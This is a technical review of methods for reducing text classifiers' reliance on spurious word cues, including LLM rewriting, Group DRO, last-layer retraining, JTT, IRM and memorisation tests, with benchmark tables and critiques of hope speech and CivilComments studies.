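A language model can replace a suspicious phrase with another that keeps the sentence intact. In *RAZOR*, Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024) do this without a list of suspicious words. Their program scores each training text by how much its pattern of words and positions differs from texts with other labels. GPT-3.5 then writes several new versions of the highest-scoring texts and checks that each version keeps the original label. The version with the lowest score replaces the original, and the process repeats. The program changes only training texts, so it avoids the leak of test labels described above.

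One of their datasets is FEVER, where the task is to decide whether a passage from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. Claims with "not" are mostly false in the training data. FEVER-Adversarial has the same training set but a test set designed so that such shortcuts don't work. The other datasets are MNLI and SNLI, the collections of sentence pairs. These are the accuracies for BERT:

| Training data | Test data | Original training texts | Rewritten training texts |
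|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | FEVER | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| FEVER | FEVER-Adversarial | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| SNLI | SNLI | 91.7% | 93.2% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 70.2% | 74.1% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 83.1% | 84.8% |

The gains are largest where a shortcut is least likely to work, as one would expect if rewriting weakens shortcuts. But they are small, and most are no larger than the variation Yang and colleagues report for their scores (about 1 to 3 points). The best result is a rise in F1 from 62.8 to 67.9, or about 5 points. Yang and colleagues describe it as an increase of 8.14 points, but 8.14% is the relative increase.

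In a sample of 500 rewritten claims, the words "no" and "not" became 36% less common. Most of the negations remain, which is useful in a task where negation can decide the answer. Weakening a word's link to a label matters more than making the word less frequent, and a count of negations doesn't measure that link. Rewriting could also introduce a new cue, GPT-3.5's writing style, if the model rewrites more texts from one class than from the other.

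### A fair test of deletion

Testing deletion properly on HopeEDI would not be difficult. The word list has to come from the 22,740 training comments alone, with the threshold chosen on the validation set, and the program must then delete the same words from every test comment without access to its label. To check whether the filter leaks labels, researchers can shuffle all the labels in both the training and test data and run the whole procedure again. Nothing in the comments can predict shuffled labels, so if a model still does better than guessing, the filter must be leaking them.

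The experiment also needs a control, because deletion shortens comments and acts as noise during training. For each word on the list, the control deletes a random word that occurs about equally often. That isn't possible if the list contains every frequent shared word. A word unrelated to the label that occurs in 100 comments has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of never appearing in the hope class, so almost no frequent words would be left for the control. A narrower list solves this, such as one with only the words that people judge to be spurious.

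Both versions should also be tested on comments from another source, because HopeEDI's test comments come from the same collection as its training comments and share their accidental cues. One candidate is the English part of the PolyHope data that Abiola and colleagues used. Its training set has 2,245 comments without hope and 2,296 with one of three kinds of hope. Because about half of the comments are hopeful, the model's predictions would first need a correction for the new base rate. The two datasets also define hope differently, which would lower every score, but this should affect the model without deletion and both versions with deletion similarly. If the listed words do mislead the model, deleting them should help more than deleting random words, and the difference should be larger on PolyHope than on HopeEDI.

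## Can training methods make a model rely less on word cues?

Training methods can make a model rely less on a word cue. The clearest gains come from experiments in which researchers planted the cue and so knew what to correct. Gains on real data with a scarce class are harder to interpret because several of the methods also balance the classes. On CivilComments, the usual text benchmark for this work, balancing alone could explain much of the improvement.

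### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a handful of negative reviews that mention Spielberg hardly affect the result. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) instead minimises the loss on whichever group the model currently handles worst. It needs to know the group of every training text. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, give the objective, which for k groups is

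minimise over models: max over q of (q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + q_kL_k)

Each L is the average loss on one group, and the q's are nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the largest loss. If four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5, the objective is 1.5, even if the last group contains only five texts. In practice, the program shifts weight gradually towards groups with high losses.

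Park and colleagues also propose a method of their own, SCER, which adds a penalty on the network's internal representations (embeddings). It averages the embeddings of each group. The difference between two groups with the same label but different cues gives a "spurious" direction, and the difference between two labels with the same cue gives a "core" direction. The loss is then

total loss = worst-group loss + λ₁ × S − λ₂ × C

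S measures how strongly the classifier's weights follow the spurious direction, C does the same for the core direction, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each term. These are the results for BERT, with MNLI groups defined by the label and by whether the second sentence contains a negation:

| | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | MNLI, average | MNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
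| Ordinary training | 85.4% | 63.7% | 80.9% | 66.8% |
| Resampling | 82.2% | 73.3% | 77.2% | 72.3% |
| Group DRO | 81.8% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 76.0% |
| SCER | 81.7% | 74.0% | 80.4% | 76.8% |

The MNLI result for Group DRO is good evidence about word cues because the three labels are equally common in MNLI, so class imbalance can't explain the 9-point gain. Average accuracy also didn't fall.

SCER adds little to this. It beats the best simpler method in the table by less than one point on each dataset, about the size of the variation between runs. Part of the reason may be that the formula, as printed, takes the absolute value of every number in the difference between two groups, which discards the direction. A difference of (1, −1) becomes (1, 1), so a classifier with weights (1, −1), which depends entirely on the cue, has zero alignment with the result.

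Group labels also become impractical when there are many suspect words. Ten words can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, and HopeEDI has only 1,962 hope comments, fewer than two per combination on average. Benchmarks avoid this problem by using a few broad or overlapping groups.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another method needs group labels only for a small held-out set. It fine-tunes the network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and trains a new last layer on held-out texts with equal numbers from each group. The second stage is a logistic regression on the network's representation of each text. *UNMASK* used this kind of retraining with groups that a program had found.

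Earlier work had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out set was as imbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected *neural collapse*, in which long training squeezes the representations of all training texts in a class towards a single point, which the largest group would dominate. Held-out texts don't collapse in the same way, so a last layer trained on them might treat the groups more equally.

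Their measurements didn't support this. The collapse didn't happen within the usual training time on any of four datasets, or even after more than three times as long. They then varied the *group ratio*, the size of the small groups divided by the size of the large ones, from 0.05 to 1 while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set had a higher ratio than the training set. At equal ratios, the two methods performed about the same.

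So the benefit comes from better-balanced data, not from the two-stage procedure itself. The procedure still saves effort, because a small set is much easier to balance than a large one. It also shows that the network's representation contains enough information besides the cue for a new last layer to use. Hill and colleagues note that nobody has a solid theory of why ordinary training picks up that information.

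Retraining without group labels doesn't always work. On MNLI, every version that Hill and colleagues tried had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

When group labels are unavailable, a first model's errors can roughly substitute for them. A model that relies on "Spielberg" will get the negative Spielberg reviews wrong, so its errors should include many texts where a cue points to the wrong label. *Just Train Twice* (JTT), a 2021 method, trains one model, adds copies of the texts that model got wrong to the training data, and trains a second model on the enlarged data.

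*Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR) uses the probability p that the first model gives to the correct label, and then retrains only the last layer on weighted held-out texts. Hill and colleagues give its weights:

weight of a text ∝ (1 / number of texts with its label) × e^(−γp)

With γ = 4, a text with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of a text with p = 0.9 and the same label. With γ = 0, the second factor equals 1 and only ordinary class weights remain. AFR therefore corrects for class imbalance at any value of γ, so its gains on imbalanced data may come partly or entirely from the class weights.

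JTT has no such factor, but it can still balance the classes. In the corrected HopeEDI baseline from the deletion experiment, 56% of the errors were on hope comments. If training errors had the same pattern, giving each misclassified comment ten times the weight would raise hope comments' share of the total training weight from 9% to 27%. If the first model always predicted "non-hope", its errors would be exactly the hope comments, and JTT would be equivalent to oversampling that class.

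Interpolated learning changes the representations instead of the weights. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, use a very small BERT as the first model. Texts it labels correctly count as easy and the rest as hard. Whenever the main model trains on an easy text, the program picks a random hard text with the same label and mixes the two representations:

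mixed representation = (1 − λ) × easy text + λ × hard text

It draws λ at random between 0 and 0.5, so the easy text always contributes at least half. A positive review that mentions Spielberg might get a share of a positive review with no famous names in it. The label stays correct, but the cue is weaker. Hard texts pass through unchanged. The table gives the accuracies for BERT:

| Dataset and test | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Interpolated learning |
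|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary test | 84.9% | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| MNLI, shortcuts mislead | 62.4% | 72.5% | 75.6% |
| FEVER, shortcuts mislead | 55.9% | 64.1% | 68.7% |
| QQP, shortcuts mislead | 33.8% | 52.9% | 56.9% |
| CivilComments, average | 85.2% | 82.1% | 84.7% |
| CivilComments, minority groups | 63.5% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

These are strong results for a method that trains without group labels, and average accuracy hardly falls. The method also helped larger models, up to a 3-billion-parameter version of T5. But it could fail when one class is very scarce. If the small model labels every HopeEDI comment "non-hope", then all hope comments are hard and all the others are easy. The method then has no hard non-hope comments to mix in, so it has no effect.

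Mislabelled texts are a more general problem for error-based methods, because a good model's correct predictions on them count as errors. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare methods after flipping some of the training labels at random. On bird photographs, with 30% of labels flipped, worst-group accuracy fell from 84.6% to 2.7% for JTT and from 88.3% to 52.9% for AFR. Group DRO is also vulnerable, since a mislabelled text raises its group's loss. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy fell from 69.0% to 50.1%, below the 58.6% that Jo and colleagues list for ordinary training on the original labels. Hope speech labels are noisy, given how often the annotators disagreed, so any of these methods would need testing for sensitivity to label errors before use on HopeEDI.

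### Downweighting suspect words

*Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) starts from a list of suspect words. A word is suspect if it occurs at least three times and at least 80% of the texts that contain it have the same label. In a Chinese dataset of question pairs, 27% of the distinct words were suspect, and 41% of the training examples contained at least one. The model learned those examples faster than the rest.

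Their method, Less-Learn-Shortcut, gives each suspect word a score b, the share of its most common label plus a small amount for frequency. An example's score is the average over its suspect words, with an adjustment for sentence pairs that share many words. The weight of its loss is then

weight = 1 − β × (b − smallest b) / (largest b − smallest b)

Examples without suspect words keep a weight of 1. With β = 0.5, the most suspect examples count half as much as those.

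The gains are small. With BERT, accuracy on a set of question pairs designed to be difficult rose from 68.0% to 69.2%. After training on SNLI, accuracy on HANS, a test set where word overlap between sentences is misleading, rose from 57.7% to 59.3%. After training on MNLI, in which only 0.25% of examples contained a suspect word, HANS accuracy rose by 0.2 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets did not fall noticeably in any of these cases.

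The gains may be so modest because the weights depend on the words in an example but not on whether the example has the word's usual label. Suppose a word occurs in 90 positive and 10 negative reviews. If all 100 get a weight of 0.5, the weighted counts are 45 and 5, which is still 90% positive. The ten negative reviews, from which the model could learn that the word doesn't always signal a positive review, lose as much weight as the other ninety. The model learns less from all of them, which may delay its reliance on the word, but the cue stays almost as strong in the weighted data.

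The 80% threshold also fails on imbalanced data, for the same reason as z-scores measured against 50%. In HopeEDI, the method would flag almost every neutral word, while a word would need a likelihood ratio of about 42 to count as a hope word. Comparing each word's label rate with the base rate would fix this.

### Keeping words close to their old meaning

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"), a set of methods that don't need a list of spurious words. The methods build on an observation about how fine-tuning changes a model's representations of words. The researchers filtered Amazon reviews so that every review with "book" was positive and every review with "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Before fine-tuning, the words with the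 most similar representations to "movie" included "film" and "music", but afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed".

The same thing happens with natural cues. In an unaltered set of film reviews, the neighbours of "Spielberg" changed from similar-looking names such as "Spiegel" and "Goldberg" to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable".

NFL limits this drift. One version adds a penalty for every number θ in the network that moves away from its pretrained value θ⁰:

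total loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of (θ − θ⁰)²

Another penalises changes in each token's representation, and the simplest freezes the whole pretrained network and trains only the classifier on top. Chew and colleagues tested them on Amazon reviews and on toxic comments, where the planted cue was "people". One test set kept the cue intact. The other contained texts with the planted words but without the artificial link to the label:

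| | Reviews, cue intact | Reviews, cue broken | Toxicity, cue intact | Toxicity, cue broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Frozen network | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on changed representations | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Penalty on changed parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Trained without the planted cue | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

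The parameter penalty recovers most of the loss and lowers the score by less than 2 points when the cue is intact. The planted cue had no exceptions in the training data, so neither reweighting nor resampling could have corrected for it.

Only 8% of the original toxicity data was toxic, but Chew and colleagues discarded non-toxic comments until the classes were equal in size, so it is unknown how NFL behaves when one class is scarce. The penalty might even make things worse in that case, because it pulls every parameter back towards its starting value and the few minority examples have less total influence to counteract it.

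### Using cues that vary between sources

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) needs training data from at least two sources, called environments, in which the cue has different strengths. The idea is that a genuine signal should predict the label equally well everywhere. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, use the standard practical version, which minimises

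sum over environments of [loss + λ × (slope of the loss when all scores are multiplied by w, at w = 1)²]

The slope shows whether an environment "wants" larger or smaller scores. If it is zero, the model's confidence is already right for that environment.

A small example shows how this removes a cue. Suppose a word agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and a model gives it a score of a in favour of its usual label. The slope is a × (σ(a) − 0.7) in the first environment and a × (σ(a) − 0.9) in the second, where σ is the sigmoid function. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives a = 1.39, a probability of 0.8. The slopes are then +0.14 and −0.14, so both environments add to the penalty. Both slopes are zero only when a = 0, which means the model ignores the word. If the word agreed with the label 80% of the time in both environments, the penalty would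 be zero at a = 1.39, so the model could keep using it.

Grunenwald and colleagues created shortcuts in three ways. In the first, the label determined which artificial token they inserted. In the second, a hidden factor influenced both the label and the token (confounding). In the third, they kept more of the texts in which a feature matched the label (selection bias). They then reversed the shortcut in the test data. The table shows accuracy with ordinary training, then with IRM:

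| Source of the shortcut | Helpful book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines the token | 12% → 67% | 42% → 80% | 15% → 73% |
| Confounding | 50% → 64% | 24% → 70% | 62% → 69% |
| Selection bias | 54% → 72% | 76% → 84% | 21% → 70% |

IRM helped in all nine cases, so its success doesn't seem to depend on where the shortcut came from. On data where the shortcut still held, IRM lowered performance by 2 to 12 points.

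The method also worked on a naturally occurring link between gender and profession in short biographies, where average accuracy on the reversed test rose from 43% to 79% over ten pairs of professions. The gains were larger for similar professions, which are harder to separate without the gender cue. For one such pair, attorney and paralegal, accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

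IRM depends on having environments in which the cue's strength differs, and Grunenwald and colleagues built theirs to differ in this way. When two environments had the same cue strength, IRM was no better than ordinary training. The paper also cites earlier work in which IRM helped little when the environments were MNLI's text genres. HopeEDI's comments come from videos on several subjects, and each subject could serve as an environment, but the share of hope comments probably differs between subjects. That could be a problem, because the justification for IRM on some of these tasks assumes stable class proportions, and all three main datasets had classes of equal size.

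The experiments also show a limit of NFL. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the pretrained network (DistilBERT) and trained only a linear classifier on top, so no word could drift. Ordinary training still fell to 12% on the book reviews. A classifier can evidently use a cue already present in the pretrained representation without moving any words closer together.

### What does a gain on CivilComments show?

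CivilComments is the closest of these benchmarks to HopeEDI, because its toxic comments are scarce. Most studies use 16 groups, one for each combination of label and identity, although Hill and colleagues merge the identities into one. Jo and colleagues point out that non-toxic comments far outnumber toxic ones for every identity, and conclude that the imbalance between groups is closer to class imbalance than to a spurious cue within a class. They use this to explain why AFR performed well with noisy labels on this dataset, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

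Their counts make it possible to check how strong the identity cues are. The last two columns follow from these counts and an overall ratio of about 7.8 non-toxic comments to each toxic one:

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Toxic share | Likelihood ratio for "toxic" | Toxic share if classes were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 24,292 | 2,446 | 9% | 0.8 | 44% |
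| Female | 31,282 | 4,962 | 14% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Muslim | 10,829 | 3,125 | 22% | 2.3 | 69% |
| LGBTQ | 6,155 | 2,265 | 27% | 2.9 | 74% |
| White | 12,016 | 4,682 | 28% | 3.0 | 75% |
| Black | 6,785 | 3,111 | 31% | 3.6 | 78% |

Jo and colleagues seem right about ordinary training. No identity has a toxic share close to half, so mentioning one alone never makes "toxic" the likelier label. The model's most likely error is to miss toxic comments, and those about Christians should be the hardest to catch, since the identity cue and the base rate both favour "non-toxic".

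But identity mentions are still cues, some of them fairly strong, and balancing the classes gives them more influence on the model's predictions. If the other words in a comment carried no evidence about toxicity, a class-balanced model would label every comment that mentions Black people as toxic. Balancing could therefore replace missed toxic comments with false alarms on harmless ones, and the worst-group score alone doesn't show which kind of error it reflects.

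A model can also improve its worst-group accuracy without changing how it uses words. For example, a classifier that ignores identities might get 97% of non-toxic comments right but only 60% of toxic ones, whoever they mention. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, and its average is 92.8%. Lowering the cut-off for "toxic" could change the results to 90% of non-toxic and 80% of toxic comments right, which raises worst-group accuracy by 20 points and lowers the average to 88.9%. Published results often show the same pattern. For Group DRO, Jo and colleagues list a rise in worst-group accuracy from 58.6% to 69.0% and a fall in average accuracy from 92.1% to 89.9%.

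Several results suggest that class balancing accounts for much of the gain from these methods. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, oversampling the toxic class alone raised worst-group accuracy by 6 points. Hill and colleagues found that last-layer retraining gave no clear gain on CivilComments without class balancing, but matched the best class-balanced model with it. AFR and POTER both include class weights. POTER, Jo and colleagues' own method, favours training texts that resemble a reference set from groups where the cue is misleading, and it reaches 71.0%.

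The resampling result in Park and colleagues' table adds less evidence than it appears to, because the method probably balanced the groups rather than the classes. They list resampling as a remedy for class imbalance, and it comes within a point of SCER on CivilComments. But it also raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI by 5.5 points, even though balancing the classes changes almost nothing there.

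Two findings are evidence against this. Hill and colleagues kept the classes equal at every group ratio they tested, so the effect they found on CivilComments must come from the balance of groups within a class. The lowest ratios were artificial, though, and made the identity cue stronger than it is in the full data. Interpolated learning gives the toxic class no extra weight, yet it gained 10 points and lost only half a point of average accuracy. A simple shift in the cut-off would probably have lowered average accuracy more.

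A gain on CivilComments is therefore weak evidence that a model relies less on identity words, unless the study rules out the simpler explanation. One way is to compare the method with an ordinary model whose cut-off has been moved to get the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data. Another is to report false alarms on non-toxic comments that do and don't mention each identity. If a method narrows the gap between the two at the same overall false alarm rate, it has probably weakened the cue. In their main results, Park, Korakakis and Jo and their colleagues report only an average and a score for the worst or minority groups, which can't show whether the model relies less on identity words.

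### What the methods cost

Average accuracy usually falls a little, for the same reason it did when Wang and Culotta removed spurious words. Last-layer retraining seems to lower it the least, since Hill and colleagues found average accuracy close to that of ordinary training on all four of their datasets.

A less visible drawback is the need for group labels in the validation data. JTT and AFR don't use groups in training, but Jo and colleagues list both as using them for validation. Using worst-group accuracy to choose λ, γ or when to stop requires knowing the groups. When Jo and colleagues tried POTER without group labels on the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 89.3%. But the validation photographs had both backgrounds in equal numbers for each kind of bird, so average accuracy was already a good measure for choosing settings. A random sample of HopeEDI comments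 would not be balanced in this way, and some of its groups would be too small to use for choosing settings.

Finally, a method can suppress words that carry real meaning. Less-Learn-Shortcut treats "masterpiece" and "Spielberg" alike if both occur mostly in positive reviews. IRM is more selective, but it too would penalise a genuine word whose strength differs between sources. Grunenwald and colleagues tested it on film reviews with planted actors' names, using Morgan Freeman for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones:

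| | Original review | Name agrees with label | Name conflicts with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

The strong penalty nearly removed the effect of the names, but it also lowered accuracy on the original reviews by 4 points. Few of those reviews can have mentioned either actor, so ignoring the two names can't be the whole reason. The classifier used an average of the representations of all the words in a review, and a pretrained network may represent Freeman's name partly the same way as ordinary words of praise. If so, a linear classifier can't ignore the name without also ignoring some of the praise. With a weaker penalty (λ = 10), overall accuracy on the test reviews was slightly higher than with ordinary training (74.5% compared with 73.9%), but a conflicting name still lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

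## Is reliance on shared words a form of memorisation?

Reliance on shared words is mostly not memorisation. A model that relies on a shared word has usually learned a rule, such as "reviews that mention Spielberg are positive", and applies it to new texts. Memorisation in the strict sense means the model gets a text right only because that text, or a near copy, was in its training data. Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues suspect that their hope speech model had memorised training texts, but their experiment can't show this. A model can also rely on shared words and memorise at the same time, and a scarce class makes this easier.

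### Three meanings of memorisation

Researchers use the word for at least three things. A model can store individual texts, so that it gives one particular review the label that review had in training. It can store pairs of words and labels, such as "Spielberg" and "positive", which researchers who work on word meaning call *lexical memorisation*. And it can learn a general rule that happens to be wrong, for example that a review naming any famous director is positive. These lead to different results:

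| What the model has learned | Accuracy on training texts | New texts with familiar words | Texts with new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual texts | Close to perfect, even if the labels are random | No better than the base rate, except on near copies | No better than the base rate |
| Word–label pairs | High if most words lean towards one label | Good where a word has its usual label, poor elsewhere | New words give no help |
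| A general but wrong rule | As high as the rule is reliable | About the same as in training | The rule still applies, with the same errors |

From here on, "memorisation" refers only to the first row. The planted actors' names in GPT-2 belong in the second row because each cue was one specific name. The planted countries and cities belong in the third because BERT also reacted to place names that were new to it.

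### The inference in the hope speech study

Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues found a low macro F1 when the comments contained words that appear in both classes, and a much higher score after deleting those words. They take the low score as a sign of "some form of memorization and poor generalization". The reporting errors and the possible label leak make the rise doubtful, but even if it is real, their conclusion doesn't follow from it.

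Deleting the shared words changed the test comments as well as the model. The baseline was trained and tested on full comments, and the other model on shortened ones. A fairer comparison would test both models on the same full comments. If stored facts about shared words were causing errors in the baseline, the model that never trained on those words should do better. Testing the baseline on shortened comments would also help, because any gain would have to come from the change in the texts.

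The study also doesn't report training scores. The baseline's validation and test scores are nearly equal, but the model trained on neither set. A macro F1 of 0.99 on the training comments and 0.77 on new ones would suggest that the model had stored something specific to its training data. Scores of 0.78 and 0.77 would give little sign of this. The researchers also didn't run the most direct test, which is to remove single comments and retrain the model.

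Memorised words help a model when the same words appear again in the test set, so the relevant overlap is between training and test comments. Lekshmi Ammal and colleagues confuse this with the overlap they count, which is between hope and non-hope comments. They warn in their introduction that the overlap between hope and non-hope comments may lead people to overestimate a model's performance, but later write that it leads to underestimates.

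Shared words are poorly suited to lexical memorisation because they occur with both labels, so a classifier has no single label to store for them. Deleting them leaves the class-exclusive words, which are ideal for memorisation. If deletion affects memorisation at all, it probably makes it easier.

The baseline may still have memorised some of its training comments, but the study doesn't measure this. The model made ten passes over the data, and a network of BERT's size could probably store many of the 1,962 hope comments.

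### Separate words for training and testing

Lexical memorisation is a known problem when classifiers have to name the relation between two words. Suppose the training data contain "animal, dog", "animal, cat" and "animal, horse", where the first word is a category that includes the second. A classifier can learn that any pair starting with "animal" has this relation. It will then correctly assign the relation to "animal, cow", but will also wrongly assign it to "animal, cockpit".

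The remedy is to split the vocabulary before building the pairs, so that no word appears in both a training pair and a test pair. A classifier that only stored facts about words such as "animal" then cannot use those facts on the test pairs.

Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, studied 12,458 word pairs with 15 relations. Their classifier received the difference between the numerical representations of the two words. It was very accurate when every test pair had one of the 15 relations, but did poorly when the test included random pairs, most of which had none. Lexical memorisation could explain this result, but so could the lack of any "no relation" examples in the training data. When they added artificial unrelated pairs to that data, the results improved substantially, and they report that with suitable training the method also works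 on unseen words.

Ordinary texts can't be divided into training and test sets with no words in common, since nearly all of them contain words like "the" and "is". Named entity recognition, where a model marks the names in a text and classifies each as a person, a place and so on, comes closer because only the names need to differ. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT on several datasets for this task. F1 was 89% on CoNLL03, a collection of news stories, but only 44% on WNUT17, whose training and test sets have no names in common. They attribute the lower score to the missing overlap, but WNUT17 was designed around rare and unusual names, which would be hard to recognise even with overlap, so the gap between the two datasets overstates the effect of removing it.

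A comparison within one dataset is better evidence. *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) scored a larger model separately on test names that had and hadn't occurred in its training data. With fairly clean training labels, the model did about as well on the new names as on the familiar ones. So pretrained models can recognise names from context without relying on a stored list.

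For hope speech, a partial split would be practical. Researchers could pick some words that seem to signal hope, such as "inspiring", remove every training comment that contains them, and test the model on comments that do. They would compare it with a control model trained after removing the same number of random comments with the same labels. If the first model does worse on the test comments, the classifier normally learns about those words individually. If it does no worse, the classifier learns something more general, which could still be wrong. However, the removed words would be new only in fine-tuning. "Inspiring" appears many times in BERT's pretraining data, and BERT represents it much like other words of encouragement, so the fine-tuned model may well treat it as it treats those words.

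### Leaving out one example

Memorisation of a single text has a precise definition. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give it and credit it to a 2020 paper by Vitaly Feldman:

memorisation score = P(correct on the text, trained on all the data) − P(correct on the text, trained without it)

Each probability is the share of repeated training runs that produce a model that classifies the comment correctly. Training is repeated because two runs on the same data can give different models. Suppose 95% of models trained with an oddly worded hope comment classify it correctly, but only 20% of models trained without it do. The comment's score is the difference, 0.75. For an ordinary comment, the shares might be 98% with it and 96% without it, which gives a score of 0.02.

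Leave-one-out memorisation scores, which measure how much a model's prediction for a text changes when that text is removed from training, separate memorisation from lexical shortcuts quite well. If 72 positive reviews mention the same actor, a model trained without one of them can still learn the same cue from the other 71, so its prediction for the missing review hardly changes. Reliance on a common shared word therefore goes with scores near zero on texts where the word appears with its usual label.

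The test is less clear for very rare words and duplicated texts. If a word occurs in only one training text, leaving out that text also removes everything the model could learn about the word's label, so the test can't distinguish storing the text from storing the word. If a comment was posted twice, leaving out one copy still leaves the other, so the score is close to zero even if the model memorised the comment. Removing all the copies together fixes this second problem.

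The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Leaving out each comment in HopeEDI in turn and fine-tuning ten times would take more than 227,000 runs. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang instead trained many models on random subsets, and compared the models trained with a given example to those trained without it. Fazla and Hashemi use a substitute that needs much less computation, the average loss on an example over the whole of training. Examples that a model learns late have a high average loss. This is a weaker test, because those examples may be memorised exceptions or just difficult.

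### What BERT does with wrong labels

Another approach is to track when a model learns each example. Tänzer and colleagues gave random wrong labels to up to half of the CoNLL03 training data. No pattern in the text can predict such a label, so a model that reproduces it must have memorised it.

BERT's training had three phases. Its scores on the training and validation data first rose quickly. Both scores then levelled off for several passes over the data, and during this plateau BERT predicted the true labels of the mislabelled words. After that, it began to fit the wrong labels, and its validation score fell. During the plateau, having 30% of the labels wrong lowered validation performance by only 0.9%. RoBERTa and DeBERTa went through the same phases, but a BERT without pretraining had no plateau.

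They also counted *forgetting events*, in which a model gets an example right after one pass and wrong after the next. These are the shares of training examples with at least one:

| Model | CoNLL03 (news) | JNLPBA (biology) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.0% | 16.6% |
| BERT without pretraining | 9.9% | 25.5% |
| LSTM | 71.1% | 97.2% |

The examples that BERT forgot most often were atypical. The one it forgot most was an incomplete sentence about a cricket match, ending in "at The", with "The" labelled as a place. BERT learned and then forgot this label 11 times in 50 passes. One would expect roughly this behaviour from an example that no general rule supports, whereas a text that fits a common word cue should be learned early and not forgotten.

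These results made pretrained models look very resistant to memorising errors. Later work suggests that this was partly because the errors were random. Merdjanovska and colleagues collected real errors for 5,885 CoNLL03 sentences, made by the original annotators, paid online workers, automatic methods and GPT-3.5. For each set they also created artificial errors that confused the same classes about equally often, and fine-tuned a large multilingual RoBERTa on both. Here are its F1 scores on clean test data, where training on clean labels gave 94.0:

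| Source of the training labels | Error level | F1, real errors | F1, artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original annotators | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Online workers, best label chosen | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Online workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Matching against lists of names | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 |
| Hand-written rules and other models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 |

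Real errors did more harm in five of the six cases, although the artificial sets contained slightly more errors. The model also fitted real errors from the start, whereas it learned the true pattern before it fitted artificial errors, as Tänzer and colleagues had found. A smaller model and one without pretraining gave the same result.

Merdjanovska and colleagues call this immediate memorisation, but "memorisation" is probably the wrong word for much of it. They measure how much better the model's output matches the faulty labels than the true ones. A model that had learned an annotator's habit would show the same gap. In one of their examples, an online worker labelled "Swiss" as a location. If workers often did this, a model could learn to label nationalities as locations without memorising any sentence. Merdjanovska and colleagues themselves suggest that real errors have patterns a model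 can learn.

There is better evidence that the model stores word–label pairs. When a name was mislabelled in the training data, the model often got the same name wrong in the test data, but it mostly got such names right when the errors were artificial and infrequent.

Stopping training early may not help much with hope speech, because disagreements about comments like "God gave us a choice" are unlikely to be random. In *NoiseBench*, stopping at the best possible moment raised the average F1 over all versions of the training data, including the clean one, only from 77.2 to 77.8. Training on just the correctly labelled sentences raised it to 86.0, but that requires knowing which labels are correct.

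### A rule with memorised exceptions

A model can rely on a word cue and also memorise the exceptions to it. In SNLI, for example, it can learn to predict contradiction from the word "nobody" and memorise the 13 examples where "nobody" appears with a different label. Memorising those examples won't help it classify a new exception.

Fazla and Hashemi show how this might begin. They analyse an idealised, very wide network with a genuine signal of strength c and a cue of strength s that agrees with the label in a share α of the examples. The margin is the model's score in favour of the correct label. At the start of training it grows at these rates:

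cue agrees with the label: ½ × [c + s × (2α − 1)]

cue disagrees with the label: ½ × [c − s × (2α − 1)]

With α = 0.95 and a cue twice as strong as the genuine signal, the rates are 1.4c for typical examples and −0.4c for exceptions, so the model gets worse at the exceptions as it improves on the typical examples. At α = 0.75 the rate for the exceptions is zero, and below that the model improves on them from the first step. The analysis covers only the start of training, so it doesn't show what happens to the exceptions later. To fit them, a model must either learn the genuine signal better or memorise them.

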